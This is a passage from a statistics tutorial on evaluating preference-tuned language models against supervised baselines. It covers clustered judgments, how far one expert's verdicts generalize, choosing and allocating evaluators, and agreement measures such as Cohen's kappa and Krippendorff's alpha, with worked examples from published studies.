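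Later evidence suggests that the problem persists, at least for closely matched models. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports a median of 100 texts per human evaluation and notes that high-quality models may differ less often or more subtly, so detecting a difference takes more judgments. Lee checked pairwise votes directly in 2026 and found that most well-sampled model pairs in Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench would need only modest numbers of judgments for 90% power, but near-ties needed thousands. A preference-tuned model and the supervised model it started from can easily be nearly tied, especially after light tuning, so a team comparing them may need thousands of judgments.

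### When judgments are not independent

All these calculations assume that judgments are independent, which is not true of two judgments on the same prompt. If the baseline invents a fact, both evaluators are likely to notice and choose the other answer. Judgments on several questions about one document are also related, because a model that misreads the document can get them all wrong. So are judgments on several turns of one conversation, because an early mistake can spoil the later replies.

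With $m$ judgments in each group, or cluster, and a correlation $\rho$ between verdicts in the same cluster, $n$ judgments carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 100 judgments with 60 wins came from 20 documents with five questions each. If the answers to questions on the same document have nothing in common, the interval remains 50.2% to 69.1%. A modest correlation of 0.2 reduces the effective number to about 56 and widens the interval to roughly 47% to 72%. If one model always wins all five questions on a document, the study has really observed 12 wins in 20, and the interval is 39% to 78%.

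The human study by Rafailov and colleagues had more judgments than independent prompts. They assigned two people to each of 150 comparisons between DPO and another tuned model, which produced 275 judgments. They wanted second verdicts to measure how often people agreed with one another and with GPT-4, but a second verdict on a pair adds less information about the win rate than a verdict on a new pair. When the win rate is near 50%, the correlation $\rho$ between two people's verdicts is twice their agreement rate minus one. At the 73% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found among labelers, $\rho$ is 0.46, so 200 judgments on 100 pairs give as much information as about 137 independent ones.

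The error can be much larger than that. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, a factor of three means that 900 judgments give only as much precision as 100 independent ones. This finding concerns model evaluations in general, where one question may produce many scored answers. The effect should be smaller in a human study with one or two verdicts per prompt.

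The simplest remedy is to reduce each cluster to one outcome. A team can average the verdicts on each prompt, so that a split between two evaluators counts as half a win, and then calculate the mean and standard error over prompts. Each outcome must cover the largest unit that the judgments share. For example, if ten prompts quote the same medical record, the team must combine the verdicts on all ten into one outcome.

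A bootstrap estimates the interval using all the judgments. For a study with 60 documents, for example, a computer draws 60 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every judgment on each document it draws and recalculates the win rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these win rates form the interval. Drawing individual judgments instead of whole documents would repeat the mistake of treating judgments on the same document as independent.

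This method needs a reasonable number of clusters. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) is about a method of studying people through short, repeated questions in daily life. It compares a DPO-tuned model with its supervised predecessor, using a language model as the judge. The tuned model's win score was 0.520, and resampling participants gave a range of 0.486 to 0.556. This range is less precise than it looks because there were only six participants, and a bootstrap can't show how much a seventh might differ from all of them. With six clusters, a standard small-sample correction would widen a 95% bootstrap interval by about 40%. The paper rightly calls its range descriptive and its result preliminary.

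A mixed model is more flexible. In its simplest form, it adds up three terms to get the log-odds that the tuned model wins:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{win})}{\Pr(\text{loss})}=\mu+u_{\text{prompt}}+v_{\text{evaluator}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall advantage, while $u$ and $v$ allow for prompts and evaluators that favor one model more than usual. Card and colleagues recommend this family of models for human evaluations and warn that power simulations may overestimate power if they treat all raters as identical. The method suits studies in which evaluators and prompts overlap in complicated ways. Because $\mu$ describes a typical prompt judged by a typical evaluator, converting it straight into a percentage gives a figure further from 50% than the average win rate. To get the average win rate, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over prompts and evaluators.

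Clustering also makes the sample-size formula underestimate the sample needed. Card and colleagues offer simulation as a general alternative. A researcher chooses plausible values for the true win rate and for the variation among prompts and evaluators, generates thousands of simulated datasets, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of datasets in which the result is significant and in the right direction. Since the true values are unknown in advance, it is best to repeat the simulation over a range of them.

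### A real comparison, clustered by lecture

Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, studied audio descriptions, short spoken texts that tell blind and low-vision students what is on a university lecture slide. They fine-tuned several open models on example descriptions, then applied DPO using 3,052 preference pairs ranked by a language model or according to an accessibility standard.

For the head-to-head test, Psychias and Gao had an 8-billion-parameter supervised model and its DPO version describe 150 moments from lectures that neither had seen in training. Two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra-Pro and Claude Opus 5, judged each pair of descriptions in both orders. A model won a moment only if the judge chose it both times, and the calculation excludes moments with no winner. The win rate is the supervised model's, so a figure below 50% would favor DPO. The 95% intervals, clustered by lecture,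 were 38.7% to 71.1% for one judge and 46.7% to 78.1% for the other.

Both intervals include 50%, so neither judge's verdicts show that DPO helped or that it made no difference. Under the first interval, DPO's win rate on the decided moments could be as low as 29% or as high as 61%. The second is more informative because it rules out a win rate above about 53% for DPO.

These intervals are about as wide as 40 independent judgments would produce, although the test began with 150 moments. The undecided moments account for some of the loss, and clustering may account for more, since the held-out set came from 17 lectures. Sampling more moments from the same lectures would soon stop helping, because the effective sample size approaches the number of lectures divided by $\rho$ as the number of moments per lecture grows. For 17 lectures and a correlation of 0.2, that limit is 85, so the study would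 need more lectures to reach the 194 judgments required to detect a true 60% win rate reliably.

The head-to-head verdicts did not show that DPO worked, but a different method of judging the same 150 moments put the DPO model ahead of the supervised model. GPT-5.5 graded each description separately against the accessibility standard. The DPO model averaged 6.32 out of 10, with an interval of 5.96 to 6.63, and the supervised model averaged 5.37, with an interval of 4.93 to 5.81. These intervals, which are also clustered by lecture, do not overlap. The DPO average leaves out five moments for which the model produced no usable description, but they are too few to explain a gap of almost a point.

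### What the interval leaves out

Clustering by lecture accounts for variation between lectures but not between judges. Four blind and low-vision raters also judged pairs of descriptions for the project, but they never compared the supervised model with the DPO model. On the pairs they did judge, the two language models matched an individual rater's choice between 56% and 75% of the time, depending on the rater. The head-to-head intervals therefore describe the win rate across similar lectures with the two language models as judges, and the students' own win rate could lie outside them.

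The same problem arises with human evaluators. If one physician gave all 100 verdicts in the opening example, the interval from 50.2% to 69.1% covers only that physician's win rate. It doesn't account for between-evaluator variation, which is how much another physician's win rate might differ. A bootstrap over evaluators can't estimate this variation, because every resample would contain only the same physician.

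## What one expert's judgments can establish

Suppose a physician compares 400 pairs of answers, each pair answering a different medical question, and prefers the tuned model's answer in 60% of them. The standard error is 2.4 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 55% to 65%. This is good evidence that this physician prefers the tuned model and would still prefer it on new questions of the same kind. But the team probably wants to claim that physicians in general prefer it, and it has sampled only one physician.

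The win rate among experts in general is an average over many experts, so estimating it requires a sample of experts, just as estimating an average over prompts requires a sample of prompts.

### Why more prompts don't solve the problem

Each expert has a long-run win rate, the share of comparisons the tuned model would win if that expert judged very many prompts. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of these win rates across all the experts the claim is about. If a team picks $k$ of them at random and divides $n$ prompts equally among them, the variance of the overall win rate is approximately

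$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The first term is the chance variation in which experts the team picked, and the second is the chance variation in which prompts the experts judged and how they decided on the day. Only the second shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

If experts' win rates follow a bell curve with an average of 60% and a between-evaluator standard deviation of 10 points, about two-thirds of experts have win rates between 50% and 70%, and about one in six prefers the baseline. For 400 judgments by one expert, the variance is $0.01+0.0006$, so the standard error is 10.3 points. The table shows the standard error for other combinations.

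| Experts | 100 judgments in total | 400 judgments | 4,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 points | 10.3 points | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 5.4 points | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |

As an estimate for physicians in general, the 60% win rate therefore has an interval of about 40% to 80%, not 55% to 65%. Collecting ten times as many judgments from the same physician would hardly narrow it. The team would learn more about physicians in general from four who judged 25 pairs each than from one who judged 4,000. If another team repeated the 400-judgment study with a different physician, the two win rates would differ by about 10 points or more half the time.

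One evaluator's judgments form a cluster, as do several questions about one document. The correlation within the cluster is $\sigma_b^2/p(1-p)$, or about 0.04 here. Even this small correlation limits the effective sample size to 24. However many verdicts one physician gives, they provide no more information about physicians in general than single verdicts from 24 different physicians.

The 10 points is an assumption that can't be checked with only one evaluator. If $\sigma_b$ were 5 points, the interval around 60% would be about 49% to 71%. If it were 2 points, the interval would be 54% to 66%, nearly as narrow as the usual one. How far a single expert's result extends to other experts depends on $\sigma_b$, which has to come from other studies or from knowledge of the subject.

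### The same mistake with words

Psychologists who study language had this problem with their word lists. Herbert H. Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, criticized the usual practice in his 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from a 1964 paper by Coleman.

Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. An experimenter tests volunteers on a few randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that they spell the nouns better. Another experimenter picks different words and finds the opposite. Both differences are real, because the first list happened to have easier nouns and the second easier verbs. Testing thousands more volunteers on the same words would only confirm each result. The mistake is to treat a few words as if they were all the nouns and verbs in the language.

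In a single-expert study, the expert corresponds to the word list and the prompts to the volunteers. In statistical terms, the team has treated the expert as a fixed effect, which is correct if the conclusion concerns only that expert. To draw a conclusion about a whole profession, the team has to treat its experts as a random effect, meaning a sample that could have included different people. Harper, Schuldt and Bonge (1992) extended the criticism from words to people in *The Experimenter-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, arguing that few psychology studies give a valid basis for generalizing beyond the experimenters who ran them.

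In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that such tests can, in extreme cases, give false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Differences between evaluators can cause errors on the same scale. Suppose physicians on average have no preference between two models, but their individual win rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one physician judges 100 pairs, the usual test at the 5% level will find a significant difference about 38% of the time. This rises to about 63% with 400 pairs and 88% with 4,000. Adding prompts makes a false claim about physicians in general more likely because it makes one physician's real but personal preference easier to detect.

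The usual margin of error is therefore only a lower limit on the uncertainty, as Ball and colleagues point out for tests of language models. When they asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in lists of 20 items, it was right in 48% of 500 trials, with a margin of about ±4 points that accounts only for the choice of lists. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, GPT-4 was right 76% of the time.

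### A panel of three

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found the problem in their own benchmark. Eight language models summarized sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's emojis for the same 290 Bangla sentences on a 1-to-5 scale. Three was also the most common number of annotators in the 2019 human evaluations that Card and colleagues reviewed.

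Nineteen of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly under the usual test, which averages the three annotators' ratings and treats the sentences as the only sample. Sadab and Sakhawat then treated the annotators as a sample of Bangla speakers, so that a model's lead had to be large compared with how much it varied between annotators. Under this test, none of the 28 differences was significant. Leaving out one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank ranged from first to last depending on who was left out.

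They also calculated that ranking the models reliably would take 27 annotators with the same 290 sentences. No number of sentences would be enough with only three annotators, for the same reason that 4,000 prompts can't make up for having only one physician. The figure of 27 is rough, since three people are too few to show how much annotators vary. Emoji summaries are also an extreme case, because the three annotators agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Specialists checking a drug dose should agree much more often.

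### One judgment per pair

Many studies collect only one judgment on each pair of answers. That is not the single-evaluator problem if different people give the judgments. Suppose 400 randomly chosen physicians judge one pair each. The variance of the win rate is then $p(1-p)/400$, and the usual interval of 55% to 65% does apply to physicians in general. Their differences in taste are already part of the variation among the 400 verdicts. (In the exact version of the formula, the second term is $(p(1-p)-\sigma_b^2)/n$, so $\sigma_b^2$ cancels out when every judgment comes from a different person.)

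For the human study in the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, all students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford and mostly computer scientists, and asked each to judge 25 pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair came from a model tuned with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, and sampled at temperature 0. The DPO model beat it in 58% of the decisive judgments, the supervised model in 43%, and the PPO model sampled at temperature 1 in 17%. The volunteers never compared the DPO model directly with the supervised model.

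Rafailov and colleagues didn't have enough volunteers to collect two judgments on every pair, so only one person judged each of the 125 pairs that included a supervised summary. Each volunteer judged 25 pairs, so these judgments probably came from five people. If the between-evaluator standard deviation was 10 points, the standard error of the supervised model's 43% win rate is about 6.3 points. The usual formula, which ignores differences between evaluators, gives 4.5 points. If one volunteer had judged all 125 pairs, the standard error would have been about 11 points. Using five people removed much of the single-evaluator problem, although no two of them judged the same pair.

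The volunteers agreed with one another on 65% of the DPO pairs and 87% of the temperature-1 pairs, but their agreement on the supervised pairs is unknown because those pairs had no second judgments. The volunteers were also a narrow group. The formula assumes a random sample of the people the claim is about, and twenty Stanford computer scientists would not be a random sample of Reddit readers.

### Careless mistakes and consistent tastes

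An expert's verdicts can be wrong at random or wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose a profession has a settled view of which answer in each pair is better, and by that standard the tuned model's answer is better in 70% of pairs. An evaluator picks the better answer 75% of the time and makes mistakes equally often whichever model wrote it. The observed win rate will be

$$0.70\times0.75+0.30\times0.25=0.60$$

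More generally, if the evaluator is right with probability $a$ and the true win rate is $q$, the observed lead over 50% is $(2a-1)(q-0.5)$. Random mistakes therefore shrink the lead but do not reverse it, as long as the evaluator is right more than half the time. A smaller lead also takes more judgments to detect, with a win rate of 60% requiring about four times as many as 70%.

Showing the evaluator some pairs twice helps estimate how much their errors have shrunk the measured lead. Someone who is right 75% of the time on every pair, and doesn't remember the first showing, will repeat their verdict $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of the time. From that rate, a researcher can calculate the 75% accuracy and then the true win rate of 70%. The correction is only approximate because people make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones and often remember the first showing.

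A consistent taste can move the win rate in either direction. Suppose another evaluator judges half the pairs by the profession's standard and picks the longer answer in the other half. If the tuned model's answer is longer in 80% of pairs, and length is unrelated to quality, its win rate rises from 70% to 75%. If the evaluator picks the shorter answer in that half instead, the win rate falls to 45%, and the baseline appears to be the better model.

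Sadab and Sakhawat measured tastes of this kind. One annotator's ratings rose by about a third of a point for each additional emoji, a second annotator's rose by less than a tenth of a point, and a third annotator's did not rise. A model that always wrote five emojis had a large advantage with the first annotator and none with the third.

Repeating pairs does not expose a taste like this, because the evaluator will make the same choice again for the same reason. Adding evaluators helps if their tastes differ, because those differences, which $\sigma_b$ measures, partly cancel out in the average. It doesn't help with a taste that everyone shares. If all physicians like technical answers that patients can't follow, a hundred physicians will give a precise estimate of what physicians prefer but a poor guide to what helps patients.

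### One expert's ratings as an answer key

Researchers also use experts' judgments to test automatic judges. If only one expert rates each item, the rater's mistakes and personal tastes limit how accurate any automatic judge can appear.

Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, had this problem when they tried to predict how experts would rate trainees' counseling skills. They used 195 recorded role-plays from one German university. Medical students talked to a patient worried about a tick bite or a parent hesitating over a vaccination, and trainee teachers talked to parents about school. One expert rated each conversation overall on a five-point scale. Language models scored the transcripts on qualities such as empathy and structure, and a statistical model combined those scores with measures of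 voice and facial expression to predict the expert's rating. On average, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, where 1 would mean the same order.

Even a perfect predictor of quality would not have had a correlation of 1 with one expert's ratings, because a second expert would have given different ratings. Four experts had rated the same 24 parent-teacher conversations on a similar question, about how helpful the conversation was overall. The reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.53, meaning that about half of the variation in the ratings came from differences between conversations that the experts recognized in common. The rest was particular to one expert or one occasion. A predictor that matched the common part exactly would therefore have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.53}\approx0.73$ with one expert's ratings. The model's correlation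 on the parent-teacher conversations was 0.60, which is much closer to 0.73 than to 1.

Hallmen and André describe 0.73 as a rough reference rather than a strict ceiling. A model could exceed it by learning the habits of the expert who supplied the ratings, without becoming a better judge of counseling.

Averaging the four experts' ratings raised the reliability from 0.53 to 0.82. The averages correlated at only 0.57 with the single-expert ratings used as targets, but both sets of ratings contained random error. Dividing 0.57 by $\sqrt{0.53\times0.82}$ corrects for this error and gives about 0.86. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore noise, though 24 conversations are too few for a precise estimate. The correction also can't remove the effect of a standard the experts share. The four who rated the vaccination conversations had long shared a way of rating, partly settled by consensus,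 so their reliability of 0.77 to 0.85 may not hold for assessors trained elsewhere.

The same limit applies when the expert chooses between two answers. Suppose a team tests LLM judges against an expert who picks the better answer 75% of the time. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated to the expert's, a judge that is always right will match the expert on 75% of pairs, and a judge that is right 90% of the time will match on 70%. A ten-point difference in true accuracy therefore appears as a five-point difference in measured accuracy.

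### When one expert is enough

One expert may be the best evaluator a team can get. Hallmen and André mention that expert ratings take up scarce time, and for a rare disease or a narrow branch of engineering, only a handful of people may be able to tell a good answer from a plausible one. Replacing the expert with a crowd of non-experts can make the evaluation worse. If the tuned model's answer is truly better in 70% of pairs, an expert who recognizes the better answer 95% of the time will report a win rate of 68%, which takes about 58 judgments to detect. Non-experts who recognize it 60% of the time will report 54%, which takes more than 1,200. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be random, since people who can't check the facts may reward confidence and fluency. Averaging over many of them would then reduce the random error but not this bias.

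A single expert also applies the same standard throughout, which matters more for grades than for win rates. Sadab and Sakhawat's annotators gave average ratings of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35 for the same set of emojis. If each had graded different models, the most generous annotator's models would have ranked highest. In a choice between two answers, generosity cancels out because the same person judges both. A constant standard still helps when comparing two tuned versions against the same baseline. If one expert judges both versions, a preference for short answers will affect both win rates about equally, as long as the versions write answers of similar length.

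The case for using one expert is strongest when correctness matters much more than taste, because experts' win rates then can't differ much. Two experts who disagree on 3% of pairs have win rates at most 3 points apart on those pairs. The two physicians who marked medical exam answers for Savage and colleagues disagreed about that often. If physicians agreed as often about which of two answers was better, $\sigma_b$ would be no more than a point or two. The standard error for 400 judgments by one physician would then be about 3 points, roughly the same as for twenty physicians if $\sigma_b$ were 10 points.

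Few open-ended prompts are that clear-cut. Two physicians may agree that one answer leaves out a side effect and the other is hard to read, but disagree about which fault is worse. An expert can also be consistently wrong about a fact, for example after learning a treatment guideline that has since changed. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators label the same text differently, recommends allowing for differences between annotators even in less subjective tasks, and even if those differences turn out to be small. In the tick-bite conversations, one expert rated every session and a second independently rated 15% of them, which added little work and gave at least a rough check on the main expert's ratings.

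Some conclusions don't depend on what other experts would prefer. If a company is building a drafting tool for one senior engineer, that engineer's win rate is the one it needs. If a pharmacist finds that the tuned model recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug, the team can confirm the error in a reference book. It doesn't need a sample of pharmacists to know that the model can make that mistake, although one case can't show how often it happens.

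## Using several evaluators: whom to choose, how many, and how to combine them

A team that hires several evaluators must first decide whom to ask, because different groups notice different things.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and the model's answer is yes. A pharmacist will recognize that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. A trained annotator, who judges answers for a living using written guidelines, may not know this but will notice that the answer is five paragraphs long when the patient asked for one sentence. The patient can't check the medical advice either, but is the best judge of whether the answer was clear enough to follow.

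### Experts and crowds can rank the same systems differently

Machine translation provides a well-documented case. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd workers and professional translators grade the same news translations on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. For Chinese to English, they graded the output of eight machine systems and two human translators. Four of the ten show the contrast:

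| Translator | Crowd workers' grade | Professionals' grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |

The crowd workers' favorite was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. The crowd workers also saw less difference between translations. For English to German, their average grades for the ten translators spanned 0.46 points, while the professionals' spanned 1.84. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowd workers were more willing than professionals to accept subtle errors, which would produce this pattern.

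Each sentence received three professional grades but only one crowd grade, so the crowd averages contain more random error. With 2,000 passages, though, random error would hardly hide a gap as large as the one the professionals saw between the human translators and the machines. A separate group of six professionals, who marked individual errors instead of giving grades, ranked the ten Chinese-to-English translators in the same order as the first group, apart from one tie, so the ranking did not depend on a single panel.

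Experts and lay people can also disagree when neither is mistaken. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed readers pairs of short literary excerpts imitating the same famous author. In each pair, one excerpt was by a writer with a master's degree in creative writing (an MFA) and the other by a language model. The 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers gave 10,920 blind verdicts. The procedure is the same as in a comparison with a supervised baseline, except that the model is compared with a human writer.

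Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios for writing quality of 0.13 among MFA readers and 1.82 among general readers. Each ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt by the odds that they choose the human one. Because readers choose between two excerpts, these odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the odds of an AI win. The AI win rate was therefore about 27% among MFA readers and 57% among general readers. A study using only MFA readers would have reached the opposite conclusion from one using only general readers.

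The gap narrowed when the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The AI win rate on writing quality rose to 58% among MFA readers and 70% among general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues think fine-tuning removed clichés and other habits that had put the trained readers off. But measures of style such as the density of clichés explained only about 16% of those readers' penalty for recognizably artificial text, so most of it is unexplained. The choice of evaluators can therefore matter more for one model than for another, and a team can't assume that two groups who agreed about its last model will agree about the next.

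For a medical assistant that serves the public, it makes sense to ask physicians which answer is more accurate and safer, and patients which is clearer and more useful. Asking both groups which answer is better overall would mix up differences in knowledge with differences in taste.

### More prompts or more verdicts per prompt

Once a team has chosen a group of evaluators, it can spend a fixed budget on many prompts with one verdict each, or on fewer prompts with several verdicts each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated this choice for the related problem of testing models against human labels.

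They began with five sets of labels, on subjects such as toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations, and estimated how much people's labels varied in each. Their simulator then generated human labels for a set of items, along with the output of two imaginary models. The first model's labels followed the same distribution as the people's, and the second's had some random noise added, so a good study should show that the second model is worse. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each design, with 100 to 50,000 labels in total and 1 to 500 per item.

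Pandita and colleagues found that the best design depended on how they scored the models. If a model earned credit for matching the majority label, extra labels per item usually didn't help. For toxic comments, this score needed at least 2,500 labels to give a significant result, with one label on each comment. If the score instead compared the full spread of labels, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", 1,000 labels were enough, with 120 on each comment. For every dataset, at least one score needed no more than 1,000 labels, nearly always with more than ten per item, so they recommend collecting more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had also found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same budget.

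A thousand labels at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments. The simulation can favor such a design because it draws every item from one simple distribution, whereas eight real prompts could easily all be of one kind. The advice also concerns a different question from a win rate. The score called "wins" in *Forest vs Tree* counts the items on which one model's labels are closer to the human ones. In their plain-language summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for matching a majority verdict and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

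When the number of evaluators is fixed, the best way to estimate a win rate is usually to collect one verdict on each of many prompts, because a second verdict on the same prompt adds less information than a verdict on a new one. If a team can collect 400 verdicts and any two evaluators would agree on 73% of pairs, two verdicts on each of 200 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent verdicts, and four on each of 100 prompts give about as much as 168. These figures ignore differences between evaluators' overall win rates.

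Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same recommendation from real ratings. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, three for every translation, and simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets. They measured how often a repeated study agreed with every significant difference in the first. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend one rating per translation and as many documents as possible. They also recommend giving evaluators equal workloads and having the same person judge every system's output for a given document. A side-by-side comparison meets this last condition automatically. They warn that the best balance between documents and ratings per translation may differ for other tasks, where evaluators may vary more and documents less.

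How a team distributes prompts among its evaluators also affects how many labels it needs. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, revisited the earlier simulations, which had treated every label as if it came from a new person. In one of their datasets, the same raters labeled all 20 toxic comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches intact, the number of labels needed to detect a difference in majority-label accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Assigning each prompt to an evaluator at random avoids tying one set of prompts to one set of people.

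### A layout with partial overlap

To measure agreement without giving up many prompts, a team can have everyone judge a small shared set and divide the rest. Here is a layout for four evaluators who judge 100 pairs each:

| Prompts | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 (shared) | judges | judges | judges | judges |
| 26–100 | judges | | | |
| 101–175 | | judges | | |
| 176–250 | | | judges | |
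| 251–325 | | | | judges |

The team assigns prompts to rows at random and shuffles each evaluator's 100 pairs, so the evaluators can't tell which pairs are shared. All four evaluators must see the same two answers to each shared prompt, because new answers would make it a different comparison.

The 400 verdicts cover 325 prompts. If evaluators agree 73% of the time and the team first averages the four verdicts on each shared prompt, the verdicts give about as much information as 335 independent judgments, so the overlap reduces precision by about a sixth. But the overlap also lets the team compare all six pairs of evaluators on 25 prompts each. That is too few to measure any one pair's agreement precisely, since an observed agreement of 75% has a margin of error of about 17 points. It would probably be enough to identify an evaluator who agrees with the others on half the prompts when they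 agree with one another on 85%. Such an evaluator may have misunderstood the instructions.

With more evaluators, the group that grades the same items can rotate. Freitag and colleagues had six professionals and wanted three grades on every translation, so they assigned the documents in turn to all 20 possible groups of three. As a result, every professional shared some documents with every other.

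The evaluation of *Aloe*, a set of open medical models, shows what a team loses without planned overlap. In *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) invited physicians from a mailing list of 13,000 in Spain to compare four models' answers to health questions from Reddit. Forty-nine took part and gave 695 verdicts across the six possible pairings of models. Each physician saw only one pairing for any question, and none of the six comparisons showed a significant difference.

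Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that the questions were easy for all four models and that the choices came down to personal preference. That may be right, but the study could have missed moderate differences. Each pairing received about 116 verdicts on average, enough to detect a true win rate of about 63% with 80% power if the verdicts were independent. The researchers also acknowledge that the design limited their ability to study agreement, which could have tested their explanation. Win rates would be near 50% whether physicians had strong but conflicting preferences or the answers were equally good. In the first case, each physician would tend to repeat a verdict on the same pair while disagreeing with colleagues. In the second, many verdicts would be close to random. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the Aloe models' opponents were finished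 chat models from other developers.

### Calculating agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 pairs and must name a winner each time.

| | Ben prefers tuned | Ben prefers baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers tuned | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Ana prefers baseline | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which Ana and Ben gave the same verdict, here $(50+25)/100=75\%$. They would agree on some pairs even if they chose without looking at the answers. Ana chose the tuned model 60% of the time and Ben 65%, so by chance they would both choose it in $0.60\times0.65=39\%$ of pairs and both choose the baseline in $0.40\times0.35=14\%$. Chance agreement is therefore 53%.

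Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the two evaluators achieved:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.75-0.53}{1-0.53}\approx0.47$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no greater than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Cohen's kappa compares two particular evaluators, while Fleiss' kappa handles three or more, as long as every prompt has the same number of verdicts. Agreement on each prompt is the share of pairs of evaluators who gave the same verdict. If three evaluators split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the prompt scores 1/3. The average of these scores over all prompts replaces $p_o$. For $p_e$, Fleiss' kappa uses the overall share of verdicts in each category instead of separate shares for each evaluator.

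Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected if the verdicts were shuffled among the prompts. It allows some prompts to have two verdicts and others four, so it suits designs in which the overlap rotates or some evaluators drop out. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others. If the options run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", alpha can penalize opposite extremes more than neighboring options.

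Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupledESC*, used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among three licensed psychology experts. The experts compared an emotional support model with an ordinary DPO model on 100 samples. The new model's training separates choosing a strategy, such as asking a question or offering reassurance, from writing the reply. Kappa was 0.617 for fluency, 0.470 for professionalism, 0.450 for empathy and 0.431 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement, but the last three values are only moderate by the most widely used labels, which put moderate agreement at 0.41 to 0.60. The experts agreed most about fluency, which needs no training in psychology to judge. If wins had split evenly between the models, a kappa of 0.431 would mean that two experts chose the same winner for helpfulness about 72% of the time. The new model came out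 ahead on all four criteria, but its opponent was also preference-tuned, so this is not a win rate against a supervised baseline.

### Why kappa can be near zero when people agree

If one model nearly always wins, kappa can be very low even though evaluators rarely disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer the tuned model in 92 of 100 pairs, only Ana prefers the baseline in four, and only Ben prefers it in the other four. They agree on 92% of pairs. But each prefers the tuned model in 96% of pairs, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.96^2+0.04^2=92.3\%$, and kappa is slightly negative.

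Two other statistics avoid this result by defining chance differently. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) sets chance agreement at 50% for a choice between two options, which reduces the formula to $2p_o-1$. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of verdicts for the tuned model. This estimate is 50% when the verdicts split evenly and falls toward zero as they become one-sided, because AC1 is based on the assumption that evaluators who nearly always choose the same side are rarely guessing.

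| Statistic | First example | One-sided example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 75% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

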